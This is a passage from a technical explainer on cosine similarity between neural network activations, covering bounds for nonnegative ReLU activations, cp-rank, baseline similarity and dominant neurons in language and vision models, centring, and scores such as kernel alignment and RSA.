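Nonnegative vectors can reach a cosine of only 0.5. If a neuron is active for two inputs, their cosine is positive, so they must be neighbours. No three members of a ring of five are all neighbours of one another, so each neuron can be active for at most one neighbouring pair.

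Suppose a neuron has normalised activations u and v for its neighbouring pair. It contributes uv to the pair's cosine, and uv ≤ (u² + v²)/2. Summed over all neurons, the left side is the sum of the five neighbouring cosines, 5a, and the right side is at most half the sum of all squared activations, because each neuron is counted only once. Each of the five vectors has length one, so the squares sum to 5. Therefore 5a ≤ 2.5, which gives a ≤ 0.5.

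Five neurons are enough to reach a cosine of 0.5 between neighbours on the ring. The first neuron responds equally to A and B, the second to B and C, and so on around the ring. After normalisation, every active entry is 1/√2. Each neighbouring pair shares one active neuron, so its cosine is 1/√2 × 1/√2 = 1/2.

Laurent and Piovesan (2013), in *Conic approach to quantum graph parameters*, discuss the ring matrix at 0.618, which they take from work by Frenkel and Weiner, and cite a general rule that covers it. When no three inputs are all similar to one another, a matrix with no negative entries is completely positive exactly when flipping the sign of every off-diagonal entry makes it positive semidefinite. For the ring of five, the smallest eigenvalue after the flip is 1 − 2a, so the rule gives the same limit of 0.5. The gap is narrower for a ring of seven, where the limit is about 0.555 if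 activations can be negative and 0.5 if they can't. For a ring of six, both limits are 0.5.

The pattern of zeros in a similarity matrix can be drawn as a graph, with a point for each input and a line between every two inputs whose cosine isn't zero. Berman and Levy quote a 1993 theorem by Kogan and Berman that every doubly nonnegative matrix with a given graph is completely positive if and only if the graph contains no ring of odd length five or more. When all cosines are positive, as they often are after a ReLU, every pair of inputs is joined by a line, so any five inputs form such a ring and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the matrix is completely positive.

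### A test that does not need exact zeros

The ring argument uses cosines of exactly 0, which are an idealisation, but it extends to matrices without them. For any five nonnegative numbers arranged in a ring, the sum of their squares, minus twice the products of neighbours, plus twice the products of non-neighbours, is never negative. This expression is the quadratic form of the Horn matrix, which has 1 on the diagonal, −1 for neighbours and 1 for non-neighbours. A matrix is called copositive if its quadratic form is never negative for nonnegative vectors, even if it is negative for some vectors with mixed signs.

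The five numbers can be one neuron's normalised activations for the five inputs. Summing the inequality over all neurons turns squares into diagonal entries and products into cosines, so that

sum of the five neighbouring cosines ≤ 2.5 + sum of the five other cosines.

If all neighbouring cosines equal b and all others equal c, this becomes b ≤ 0.5 + c. Laurent and Piovesan give an example matrix with b ≈ 0.65 and c ≈ 0.10. It is positive semidefinite and all its entries are positive, but no ReLU layer can produce it because b exceeds c by more than 0.5.

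This example comes from taking five vectors in a plane, with an angle of 144 degrees between successive ones, and squaring the cosine between each pair. Squaring cosines removes any minus signs and always gives a doubly nonnegative matrix, but there may be no nonnegative activations that could have produced that matrix.

Matrices computed from a ReLU layer always pass the ring test, apart from rounding errors, so there is little point in running it on them. The test is more useful for matrices from other sources, such as human similarity judgements. If such a matrix violates even one of the inequalities, no ReLU layer of any width can reproduce it exactly. Passing the test does not prove that a ReLU layer can reproduce the matrix, because other copositive matrices give further inequalities that it might violate.

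The distinction also matters for methods that look for nonnegative features behind a similarity matrix. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) computes an RBF similarity matrix for each vision model and approximates it by WWᵀ, where W has no negative entries and each column is an interpretable image dimension. The paper notes that the RBF matrix is positive semidefinite and nonnegative, as this factorisation requires. The ring shows that these two properties don't guarantee an exact factorisation. But RBF matrices are always completely positive, even if the activations have mixed signs. This is because the RBF similarity of two vectors is proportional to the overlap of two bell-shaped bumps centred on them, and a bump is never negative. The paper's factorisation is still approximate, because W has only a few columns.

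### How many neurons a matrix requires

So far the layer could be as wide as necessary. The cp-rank of S is the smallest number of columns that a nonnegative matrix B can have if S = BBᵀ. Each column of B is a neuron, so a layer with fewer neurons than the cp-rank cannot produce S with nonnegative activations. Dividing each row of activations by its length doesn't change the number of columns, so S has the same cp-rank as the raw Gram matrix K.

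For signed vectors, the required number of neurons is the ordinary rank, which never exceeds the number of inputs. The cp-rank can be much larger. Jacot and colleagues use two groups of N/2 inputs, where inputs in the same group have a cosine of 0 and inputs in different groups have a cosine of 2/N. No three inputs are all similar to one another, so each neuron can again contribute to the cosine of only one pair. The N²/4 pairs with a positive cosine therefore need N²/4 neurons. Six inputs need nine neurons, compared with five for signed vectors, and 1,000 inputs need 250,000 instead of 999, even though the largest cosine between different inputs is then 0.002.

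The N²/4 example also matters for training. Jacot's team studied deep networks trained with an L2 penalty, the sum of all squared weights. The smallest penalty for weights that turn one layer's activations into given weighted sums in the next layer depends only on Gram matrices. For ReLU networks, one can therefore rewrite the whole training problem in terms of each layer's Gram matrices before and after the ReLU. As a network gets wider, its best achievable loss falls until the layers have enough neurons to produce the optimal matrices, and then stays constant.

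Jacot and colleagues prove that this plateau starts at or before N(N + 1) neurons per hidden layer, where N is the number of training inputs. To show that the number of neurons needed can grow with N², they construct a training set whose best solution has the two-group matrix in its hidden layer. A ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases then needs at least N²/4 hidden neurons to reach the optimum if the penalty is small enough.

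Ordinary data seem to require much less width. With 1,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, the loss stopped improving at a width of around 10, whereas N² is a million. The result was similar for artificial data generated by a network of width 10. Jacot and colleagues cannot guarantee that their training runs came close to the best possible loss, so 10 is an estimate. Even if it were off by a factor of a hundred, the two-group matrix would still be a very poor guide to the width real networks need.

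One reason for the difference may be that real similarity matrices are often close to matrices of low rank. *Convex Formulations for Training Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Prakhya, Birdal and Yurtsever, 2024) cites Barioli and Berman's result that a completely positive matrix of rank r ≥ 2 has a cp-rank of at most r(r + 1)/2 − 1. If the rank is 10, 54 neurons are enough to produce the matrix, for any number of inputs.

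Some similarity matrices of N inputs require more than N²/4 neurons. Bomze, Schachinger and Ullrich found examples with seven or more inputs, disproving a 1994 conjecture by Drew, Johnson and Loewy that N²/4 was the maximum. *A linear gap for the maximal cp-rank* (Lavi, 2026) shows that the maximum is at least N(N − 3)/2 for odd N ≥ 5, and at least one less than that for even N ≥ 6. An earlier result shows that it is at most N(N + 1)/2 − 4, so the maximum is now known almost exactly. With 1,000 inputs, the most demanding matrix requires between 498,499 and 500,496 neurons, about twice as many as the two-group example.

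If a layer has enough neurons to produce any completely positive matrix, the set of similarity matrices it can produce is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. For example, placing the neurons of two layers side by side and dividing all activations by √2 produces the average of their similarity matrices. If the quantity to minimise is also convex, there are no local minima in which an optimiser could get stuck. *Convex Efficient Coding* (2026) uses this to rewrite a family of problems, including some ReLU autoencoders, as searches over similarity matrices instead of weights. The argument fails when the layer has too few neurons, because the combined neurons may not fit in it.

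*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) applies the same idea to sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. The limit on the number of features no longer matters once the dictionary has N(N + 1)/2 features, where N is the number of inputs. A million inputs would require about 500 billion features, so the condition describes an idealised limit more than any real autoencoder.

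### How hard it is to find the activations

These problems can be hard to solve even though they are convex. A computer can quickly check whether a matrix is doubly nonnegative by computing its eigenvalues to some precision and looking at its entries. But checking whether it is completely positive is NP-hard, as *Hardness of some optimization problems over correlation polyhedra* (2026) notes, so there is probably no method that stays fast for all large matrices. Prakhya and colleagues faced this difficulty when they expressed the training of a two-layer ReLU network as a convex problem with a completely positive matrix. They required the matrix to be only doubly nonnegative instead, which makes the problem solvable in polynomial time but admits matrices like the ring at 0.618. They then need another, approximate step to turn the solution into network weights.

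In *Constrained Nonnegative Gram Feasibility is ∃ℝ-Complete* (March 2026), Majumdar considers a harder version of the question, in which only part of the matrix is known. Some dot products are given, and others must satisfy linear equations, such as one entry being the sum of two others. The problem is to decide whether a layer with r neurons and nonnegative activations can meet all these conditions. For every fixed r ≥ 2, this is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Problems of this difficulty are called ∃ℝ-complete. They are at least as hard as NP-complete problems, and most researchers believe they are harder.

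The proof uses dot products to encode arithmetic. In a two-neuron layer, two inputs whose activations have length one and a dot product of 0 must have the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), up to the order of the neurons. If another input has a dot product of 1 with the second, its activations are (x, 1) for some x ≥ 0. Its dot product with the first is x, so x is an entry of the matrix. Two inputs with activations (x, 1) and (y, 1) have a dot product of xy + 1, which encodes multiplication. The linear equations between entries encode addition, and any polynomial system can be built from these two operations.

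Majumdar's result concerns only raw dot products, and its proof depends on the linear equations. The vector (x, 1) has length √(x² + 1), which must be free to vary, so the construction doesn't carry over directly to a cosine matrix with ones on its diagonal.

Majumdar leaves open how hard the problem is when the whole matrix is given and there are no extra equations. Known results give a partial answer. If r is fixed, the problem can be solved in polynomial time because the only unknown is how to rotate the vectors into r nonnegative coordinates. At most r² numbers describe the rotation, however many inputs there are, and polynomial systems with a fixed number of unknowns can be solved efficiently. If r can vary with the problem, a large enough r makes it equivalent to checking complete positivity, so it is at least NP-hard. Whether it is also ∃ℝ-complete remains unknown.

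Finding the best approximation is hard even with two neurons. *Strong NP-Hardness of Rank-2 Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Vandaele, October 2026) proves that finding the two nonnegative neurons whose Gram matrix is closest to a given matrix is strongly NP-hard, even if the given matrix is completely positive. "Strongly" means that the problem stays hard even when all the numbers in the matrix are modest in size.

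These are all worst-case results about recovering activations from a matrix. They don't apply to computing S from known activations, and they don't rule out good approximate factorisations of the matrices that occur in practice.

### Where the limits apply

The limits hold whenever the recorded numbers cannot be negative. The most common case is ReLU outputs, including their averages or maxima over image positions. The limits also apply to probabilities, such as a classifier's output after softmax, which makes its scores positive and sum to 1. They apply to the features of most sparse autoencoders too, since these are zero or positive. Because very few of these features are active at a time, the bound on the mean is low. With 32 equally active features out of 16,384, it is about 0.002, and many pairs of inputs may have a cosine of exactly 0.

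Whether cosine similarities can be negative depends on where the activations are recorded. The weighted sums just before a ReLU can have any sign, so a layer can have negative cosines before the ReLU but not after it. Values in a transformer's residual stream can also be negative, because each block can add negative numbers and the total isn't constrained to be nonnegative.

Other activation functions also allow values outside these limits. Tanh produces activations between −1 and 1. GELU, which many transformers use, is a smooth function similar to ReLU, but it is slightly negative for negative inputs, with a minimum of about −0.17. Even these small negative values invalidate the proof, since the activation vectors (−0.17, 0) and (1, 0) have a cosine of −1. In practice, large positive activations usually dominate a GELU vector, so strongly negative cosines are less likely than this example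 suggests. But a cosine of exactly 0 no longer implies that two inputs have no active neurons in common.

Centring removes the limits even for a ReLU layer. The centred activation vectors sum to zero, so the entries of their Gram matrix also sum to zero. The diagonal entries are squared lengths, so unless all inputs have identical activations, their sum is positive and some off-diagonal entries must be negative. The corresponding cosines are then negative too.

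Rotating the activations leaves S unchanged, so the limits still hold. A rotated copy of a ReLU layer may have many negative activations, but its cosines still lie between 0 and 1 and its matrix is still completely positive. A matrix that satisfies every limit may therefore come from activations with mixed signs. But if a matrix has a negative entry or violates a ring inequality, at least one of the activations behind it must be negative.

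## Baseline similarity and the effect of centring

Activations for two unrelated inputs usually have a nonzero cosine, around 0.5 in many layers and above 0.9 in some. This typical value is the layer's baseline similarity. A cosine of 0.5 indicates a strong resemblance if the layer's baseline is 0.1, but no more resemblance than between unrelated inputs if the baseline is 0.5.

### One random ReLU layer

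Even an untrained layer has a positive baseline similarity, which we can calculate for a wide ReLU layer. Suppose the weights are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, there are no biases, and the angle between two inputs x and y is θ. The inputs' lengths only scale the activations, so we can set both lengths to 1.

1. A neuron's weighted sums for x and y depend only on the part of its weight vector that lies in the plane of the two inputs. This part has a random length r and a random direction α, measured from x, with all directions equally likely. The two sums are r cos α and r cos(α − θ).
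2. The neuron contributes to the dot product only if both sums are positive. Each input activates the neuron for half of all directions, and the two halves overlap in an arc of π − θ.
3. Averaging cos α cos(α − θ) over the full circle, with zero outside that arc, gives (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/4π. The average of r² is 2, so the average contribution per neuron is (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/2π.
4. Setting θ = 0 gives the average squared activation, which is 1/2. In a wide layer the actual averages are close to these expected values, so dividing one by the other gives the cosine after the layer:

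(sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/π.

Jakub and Nica (2023), in *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, trace the underlying formula to work by Cho and Saul in 2009.

| Angle before the layer | Cosine before | Cosine after |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.32 |
| 120° | −0.50 | 0.11 |
| 180° | −1 | 0 |

Two perpendicular inputs have a cosine similarity of 0, but their activations have a cosine similarity of 1/π ≈ 0.318 because about a quarter of the neurons respond to both by chance.

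### Many layers

The activations for two perpendicular inputs have a cosine of 0.32 after one random ReLU layer, 0.49 after two, 0.60 after three, 0.68 after four and 0.87 after ten.

The angle keeps shrinking, but more slowly with each layer. *ReLU soothes the NTK condition number and accelerates optimization* (Liu and Hui, 2023) shows that a small angle θ shrinks by about θ²/(3π) per layer. 1/θ therefore grows by about 1/(3π) per layer, so after many layers θ is roughly 3π divided by the number of layers. After 100 layers, inputs that started out perpendicular are about 5 degrees apart. Without the ReLU, wide random layers leave angles unchanged at any depth.

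These figures assume infinitely wide layers. In a layer with n neurons, Jakub and Nica find that random fluctuations shrink a small angle by a further factor of about e^(−1/n). For 256 neurons this is only 0.4% per layer, but the percentage stays the same as the angle gets smaller, so the angle eventually falls exponentially with depth. The extra shrinkage exceeds the infinite-width effect when θ drops below about 3π/n, which happens when the network is roughly as deep as it is wide. In simulations with 5,000 random networks of width 256, their formula matched the average decline, which was faster than the infinite-width formula predicted.

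Convolutional layers can behave differently. In *A Johnson–Lindenstrauss Framework for Randomly Initialized CNNs*, Nachum, Hazła and colleagues (2021) passed pairs of images through one random convolutional layer with a ReLU. The cosines hardly changed for photographs and pictures of clothing, but followed the formula above for random noise. This is because each filter covers only a small patch, so the formula applies to pairs of patches rather than whole images. In a simple black-and-white image with large uniform areas, two white patches have a cosine of 1, which the layer leaves unchanged, and a black patch contributes nothing before or after the layer. In general, if two images have a cosine of ρ, the expected cosine after the layer lies between the larger of ρ and 0 and (1 + ρ)/2. For perpendicular images, this range is 0 to 0.5.

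### The shared offset and normalisation layers

The value 1/π comes from the neurons' nonzero average output. If a neuron's weighted sum has a standard normal distribution, its average output after the ReLU is 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40. Every activation vector is therefore the same constant vector, with about 0.40 in every position, plus fluctuations that depend on the input. For perpendicular inputs, the fluctuations are independent and cancel in the dot product, leaving only the constant part. Dividing its contribution of 1/(2π) per neuron by the average squared activation of 1/2 gives 1/π.

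Subtracting the constant brings the cosine of perpendicular inputs back to 0. It also lowers the other cosines. For inputs 60 degrees apart, the cosine after the layer is 0.43 instead of 0.61.

Layer normalisation, a standard step in many networks, does something very similar. For each input, it subtracts the average activation over all neurons and then rescales the vector to a fixed length. *On the impact of activation and normalization in obtaining isometric embeddings* (Joudaki, Daneshmand and Bach, 2023) proves that in very wide random networks with this step after every activation function, the cosine matrix approaches the identity matrix as depth increases. If c is the largest absolute cosine between two different inputs, then in ReLU networks c/(1 − c) shrinks by a factor of at least (3π − 4)/(2π − 2) ≈ 1.27 per layer. A largest cosine that starts at 0.5 is therefore at most 0.09 after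 ten layers. Without normalisation, even perpendicular inputs would have a cosine of 0.87 after ten layers.

Joudaki and colleagues show in simulations that the matrix can stay far from the identity if normalisation comes before the activation function. The ReLU then adds a new offset that nothing removes. Normalisation that only divides each activation vector by its length, which many transformers use, also can't remove an offset.

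Training can move the baseline in either direction. In *Exchangeability and Kernel Invariance in Trained MLPs*, Tsuchida, Roosta and Gallagher (2018) show that the random-ReLU formula can still hold in hidden layers after training, on average over random starting weights. Their proof requires each input's incoming activations, scaled to length one, to sum to about zero. ReLU outputs scaled this way sum to at least 1, so they cannot meet this condition. The formula is therefore a rough guide at best for trained ReLU networks, and the baseline must be measured.

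### Baselines in trained networks

The best-known measurement is by Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*. They ran 5,000 captioned photographs through three trained models and computed the cosine for every pair of outputs within each model:

| Model | Mean cosine | Lowest cosine |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, an image classifier | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Image encoder of CLIP | 0.47 | 0.05 |
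| Text encoder of CLIP | 0.51 | 0.01 |

Most of these pairs show or describe unrelated scenes, so unrelated inputs have a cosine of about 0.5 in these models. In a 512-dimensional space, the cosines of random directions have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 0.04, so anyone who expected random directions would see 0.5 as strong evidence of similarity.

Liang and colleagues call this concentration the cone effect, because all the vectors lie in a narrow cone. They stress that none of the three models applies a ReLU just before the output. This seems to be wrong for ResNet-18, whose standard version applies a ReLU at the end of each block, right before the final averaging. The two CLIP encoders do support the point that the effect doesn't depend on a final ReLU, since their outputs can have any sign, yet no pair of the 5,000 had a negative cosine.

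The effect occurs without training or real data. In an untrained ResNet the mean cosine was 0.99, and the cone appeared even when the inputs were random noise. Small random networks showed hardly any cone without a nonlinear activation function. With the sigmoid function, two layers were enough for a mean cosine of 0.99, presumably because sigmoid outputs are all positive and, in such a network, close to 0.5. Each of 25 random initialisations of the same model produced a separate cone, so the direction that all inputs share depends mostly on the random starting weights, at least before training.

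The baseline also depends on the inputs. Restrepo, Martins and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision–Language Embeddings*, compared four models on four medical and four everyday datasets. They normalised all the vectors, averaged them and reported the length R of the average. R² equals the mean of all the entries in the cosine matrix, including the diagonal, which makes the results easy to convert:

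| Images | CLIP | MedSigLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs (COCO-QA) | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Indoor scenes (DAQUAR) | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR) | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Retinal photographs (BRSET) | 0.97 | 0.53 |

The 0.48 for everyday photographs is close to the 0.47 that Liang's team measured for CLIP. For chest X-rays, CLIP's baseline is nearly twice as high. Restrepo and colleagues attribute this to the low diversity of medical data and say that medical datasets consistently have narrower cones. That holds for three of their models but not for MedSigLIP, which was trained on medical images and spreads X-rays out more than indoor scenes. A reasonable interpretation is that a model separates the kinds of images it has learned to tell apart and represents other images similarly.

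Baseline similarity varies even more among language models. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports that the average cosine between the last-token activations of different prompts is about 0.2 in a Llama and a Mistral model and about 0.8 in a Pythia model, with little variation over layers. *Lost in State Space* (2026) cites a mean cosine of about 0.99 (a typical angle of 8 degrees) for averaged token vectors from BERT, an older language model. It reports 0.9999 (0.8 degrees) for the internal states of Mamba-130M, a language model that carries a memory from token to token. These vectors may still contain information about the inputs, but it appears only in the third decimal place of the cosine for BERT and the fifth for Mamba.

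### How an offset sets the baseline

Most of these baselines fit one simple picture. Suppose the activation vectors scatter around a mean vector μ, and the deviations of unrelated inputs are perpendicular to μ and to each other. If a typical deviation is d times as long as μ, the dot product of two inputs is ‖μ‖² and each squared length is ‖μ‖²(1 + d²), so the baseline is

1/(1 + d²).

The baseline is 0.5 when the inputs are as far from their mean as the mean is from the origin.

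*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) averages the activation vectors for each vocabulary token in GPT-2 and Gemma-2, and measures how these averages scatter around their common centre. In GPT-2, d is around 0.8 in the early and middle layers, which would give a baseline of about 0.61, and falls to 0.3 in the last layer, which would give about 0.92. In the deeper layers of Gemma-2, d is 0.6 to 0.7, which would give a baseline of about 0.7. The averages vary less than the individual activations do, so the true baselines are probably somewhat lower.

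The offset can grow during training. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*, tracked a small Qwen3 language model through training. The mean vector became longer relative to the activations, especially in the early and middle layers, and stayed closely aligned with their strongest direction. Among the largest 0.1% of activations in deep layers, the mean accounted for almost none of the squared size early in training and typically for about 95% late in training.

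### A few dominant neurons

The offset is spread evenly over all the neurons in a random ReLU layer, but in many language models it is concentrated in a handful. For example, suppose 767 neurons in a 768-neuron layer vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Based on those neurons alone, unrelated inputs have cosines near 0. If the last neuron always outputs 28, it carries no information about the input, but it adds 28² = 784 to every dot product and every squared length. The other neurons add about 767 to each squared length, so the baseline rises to about 784/1,551, or 0.5.

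Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, looked for such neurons in four language models. A cosine is a sum over neurons, in which neuron i contributes uᵢvᵢ/(‖u‖‖v‖), so one can calculate each neuron's share of the average. They did this for 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia:

| Model and layer | Mean cosine | Share of the top neuron |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% |
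| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | more than 99% |

In the last layer of XLNet, one neuron had an average activation of 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

A constant neuron would raise all the cosines without changing their order much. But the dominant neurons also vary a lot, which is worse because they then determine which pairs look similar. Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top neuron and checked how well the new cosines predicted the old ones. The new cosines explained only 5% of the variance in the old ones in BERT's layer 11, and 3% in XLNet's last layer. In GPT-2's last layer they still explained 82%, but removing the top three neurons reduced this to 23%. A similarity matrix from these layers therefore mostly reflects the activity of one to five neurons.

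The neurons that dominated the cosine were not the ones that mattered most for the models' predictions, although the mismatch was smaller in BERT. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this by setting individual neurons to zero and measuring how much the predicted words changed. The activations of the neurons that dominated the cosine were strongly related to a token's position and to punctuation.

The size of the largest activations varies among newer models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while the largest in Llama-3-8B were 30 to 40. The problem also occurs in speech and image models. *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (2025) reports dominant neurons in speech models, where vectors from the same recording were hardly more similar than vectors from different recordings. In image encoders, *Activation Quantization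 of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) traces high cosine similarities between certain patches of different images to very large activations in the same few neurons.

Not all dominant neurons are noise, though. *Embracing Anisotropy* (2026) lists what activates some of them when a language model reads biology questions. One neuron reached 2,044 on the start-of-text marker and 326 on the word "The", but its next strongest responses, at about 150, were to "lipids" and "biology".

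### Two ways to subtract a mean

The usual remedy for an offset is centring: subtract each neuron's mean over all the inputs, then compute the cosines. In the earlier example with A = (3, 4, 0), B = (4, 3, 0) and C = (0, 3, 4), the three neurons have means of 7/3, 10/3 and 4/3. Multiplying the centred vectors by 3 to avoid fractions, which doesn't affect the cosines, gives

- A: (2, 2, −4)
- B: (5, −1, −4)
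- C: (−7, −1, 8)

The dot product of A and B is now 24 and their squared lengths are 24 and 42, so the cosine is 24/√(24 × 42) = 0.76.

The other version is the (Pearson) correlation familiar from RSA, which subtracts each input's own mean over its neurons.

| Pair | Raw cosine | Neuron means subtracted | Input's own mean subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| A and C | 0.48 | −0.92 | −0.50 |
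| B and C | 0.36 | −0.95 | −0.85 |

Both kinds of centring introduce negative numbers, so the 0-to-1 bound for nonnegative activations no longer holds.

Subtracting an input's own mean removes only the direction in which all neurons are equally active. In a wide random ReLU layer, the offset lies exactly in this direction, so subtracting either the input's own mean or the neuron means works. The two give different results when the offset is in one neuron. In the layer where one neuron out of 768 always outputs 28, the average over all neurons is only about 0.04. Subtracting that average from every activation leaves the baseline at 0.5, while subtracting the neuron means brings it to 0. Using a correlation therefore does not prevent a high baseline in language models with dominant neurons.

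If every normalised vector has the same cosine with the mean direction, the effect of subtracting the mean of the normalised vectors is easy to predict. With a baseline of b, a raw cosine of c becomes

(c − b)/(1 − b).

After correction, a raw cosine of 0.85 becomes 0.81 at a baseline of 0.2, as in the Llama model above, but only 0.25 at a baseline of 0.8, as in Pythia. Real vectors don't meet the condition exactly, so centring the activations is better than correcting the cosines afterwards.

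Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, compare uncentred activations to stars in a distant galaxy, which all appear in nearly the same direction from Earth however far apart they are. They sorted the activations of two models into clusters and computed the cosines between the cluster centres. Centring lowered the mean cosine from 0.362 to 0.002 in the language model Pythia-160M and from 0.298 to −0.001 in the vision model DINOv2. They take the near-zero values as consistent with an even spread in all directions. But centred vectors sum to zero, so their average cosine will usually be close to zero whatever their arrangement. For example, two tight clusters on opposite sides of the origin would have cosines of about 1 within each cluster and about −1 between them, which would also average about zero.

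Centring also doesn't help when a dominant neuron varies a lot. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore standardised the activations, dividing each neuron's centred activations by their standard deviation. The cosines then agreed better with human judgements of word similarity, and the apparent decline in quality in the later layers disappeared. Brzozowski and Chung object that standardising depends on the choice of axes, which is arbitrary in a transformer's residual stream. Standardising does make the result sensitive to rotation, but it still seems worthwhile if one or two neurons determine most of the matrix. This is easy to check first by computing each neuron's share of the cosine.

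### The mean depends on the set

A raw cosine depends only on the two inputs being compared, but after subtracting each neuron's mean, it also depends on the other inputs in the set. The raw cosine between A and B is 0.96 whatever other inputs are included. When A and B are centred together with C, their cosine is 0.76, and adding a fourth input, (0, 4, 3), raises it to 0.88. If A and B are the only inputs, their centred cosine is −1, as it is for any two different inputs centred on their own, because their mean lies halfway between them.

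Centring therefore biases the cosines in small sets towards negative values. If n centred vectors have equal lengths, their average pairwise cosine is −1/(n − 1), the lowest average possible for n vectors. For three inputs, this is −0.5. The −0.92 for A and C is partly a result of having only three inputs, so it isn't evidence that the network represents A and C as opposites.

Centring also makes cosines unreliable for inputs close to the mean, which are the most typical inputs in the set. Their centred vectors are very short, so small fluctuations can turn them in any direction. Researchers can make centred values comparable between studies by subtracting the same mean, computed once on a large and varied reference set, though the choice of reference set still determines what counts as average.

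### When the mean carries information

Centring removes whatever the inputs have in common, which is sometimes what one wants to study. The high cosines between chest X-rays in CLIP partly reflect the fact that X-rays look alike. After centring on X-rays alone, the matrix shows how they differ, but no longer that they form one close group. *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers* (2025) subtracts a separate mean for every image before comparing the patches within it. This removes a high baseline and makes it easier to see how the similarity changes from layer to layer. It presumably also removes information about the image as a whole, which is harmless when studying how patches differ but would ruin a comparison between images.

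Centring needs particular care when a set contains both images and text. CLIP places images and captions in two separate cones, and Liang and colleagues found that the centres of these cones are 0.82 apart on a sphere of radius 1. Subtracting the mean of the whole set puts the origin between the two groups, so the difference between image and text becomes the main pattern in the matrix. Subtracting each group's own mean removes that difference. Restrepo and colleagues moved the two groups towards each other by varying amounts and trained a simple classifier on each result. Classification improved on all datasets when the groups were moved part of the way, but became slightly worse again in some cases when they were moved all the way, mainly for the medical models on retinal photographs. They attribute this decline to a loss of information specific to images or text.

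Removing the mean from text embeddings seems to have a real but small benefit. *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (2025) found a mean direction that was nearly the same across languages. Removing it improved classification by 0.13 to 0.76 percentage points in four models whose mean embedding had a length of at least 0.5, a threshold chosen after seeing the results. Whitening, which also rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, made every tested model worse. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) argues that the narrow cone is not purely a defect, because concentrating on a few strong directions may help a model generalise and may partly reflect the syntax of language.

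## Comparing two similarity matrices

The usual scores for comparing two similarity matrices differ mainly in what is subtracted from the matrices before the comparison. Depending on this choice, two unrelated layers can score 0.98 or close to 0.

The three inputs A, B and C from earlier can serve as a test case. Their cosines are 0.96 for A and B, 0.48 for A and C, and 0.36 for B and C. We can compare these cosines with the similarities in two simple layers of two neurons each. The AB layer gives A and B the activations (1, 0) and C the activations (0, 1), so it groups the two most similar inputs. The BC layer gives A the activations (1, 0) and both B and C the activations (0, 1), so it groups the two least similar inputs. A useful score should be high for the AB layer and low for the BC layer.

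### Alignment without centring

The simplest score treats each matrix as one long vector and takes the cosine between the two vectors:

alignment(K, L) = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖).

Here ‖K‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For S and the AB layer's matrix, the products sum to 3 + 2 × 0.96 = 4.92. The norms are 2.36 and 2.24, so the alignment is 0.93. For the BC layer, the products sum to 3 + 2 × 0.36 = 3.72, and the alignment is 0.71.

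The BC layer's score of 0.71 is high for a layer that groups the wrong inputs. Most of it comes from the diagonal, which is all ones in every cosine matrix and contributes 3 of the 3.72. The diagonal matters less as the number of inputs, n, grows, because it has only n of the n² entries. But nonnegative activations cause a similar problem that adding inputs doesn't solve.

Suppose the off-diagonal cosines in both matrices scatter around c with a standard deviation of s, and the two matrices are otherwise unrelated. The average product of two matching entries is then c × c = c², and the average squared entry in either matrix is c² + s². For many inputs, the alignment is therefore about

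c² / (c² + s²).

With c = 0.32, the baseline for perpendicular inputs after one random ReLU layer, and s = 0.05, the alignment c²/(c² + s²) is 0.1024/0.1049 = 0.98. This is the null score, the value the comparison gives for unrelated representations. The alignment would still be 0.98 if the photographs shown to one of the networks were shuffled, so only the range from 0.98 to 1 is left to reflect real agreement.

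Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, trace uncentred alignment to work by Cristianini and colleagues in 2001. Its original purpose was to choose a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two inputs, by comparing the kernel's matrix with an ideal matrix based on class labels. The mean is a problem when choosing kernels too. According to Hofer and v. Mohrenschildt (2026), in *The Confidence Score*, kernels with a larger mean can get higher alignment scores without being any better for the task.

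### RSA: correlating the off-diagonal entries

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids both problems by leaving out the diagonal and subtracting the mean:

1. List the entries below the diagonal of each matrix. The entries above it are copies, so n inputs give n(n − 1)/2 numbers, or 499,500 for 1,000 inputs.
2. Subtract each list's own mean.
3. Take the cosine between the two lists, which is their Pearson correlation.

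For S, the list is 0.96, 0.48, 0.36, and subtracting the mean of 0.6 leaves 0.36, −0.12, −0.24. For the AB layer, the list is 1, 0, 0, which becomes 0.67, −0.33, −0.33. Its correlation with S is 0.98. For the BC layer, the correlation with S is −0.65, which correctly reflects that the two matrices differ in which pairs are similar.

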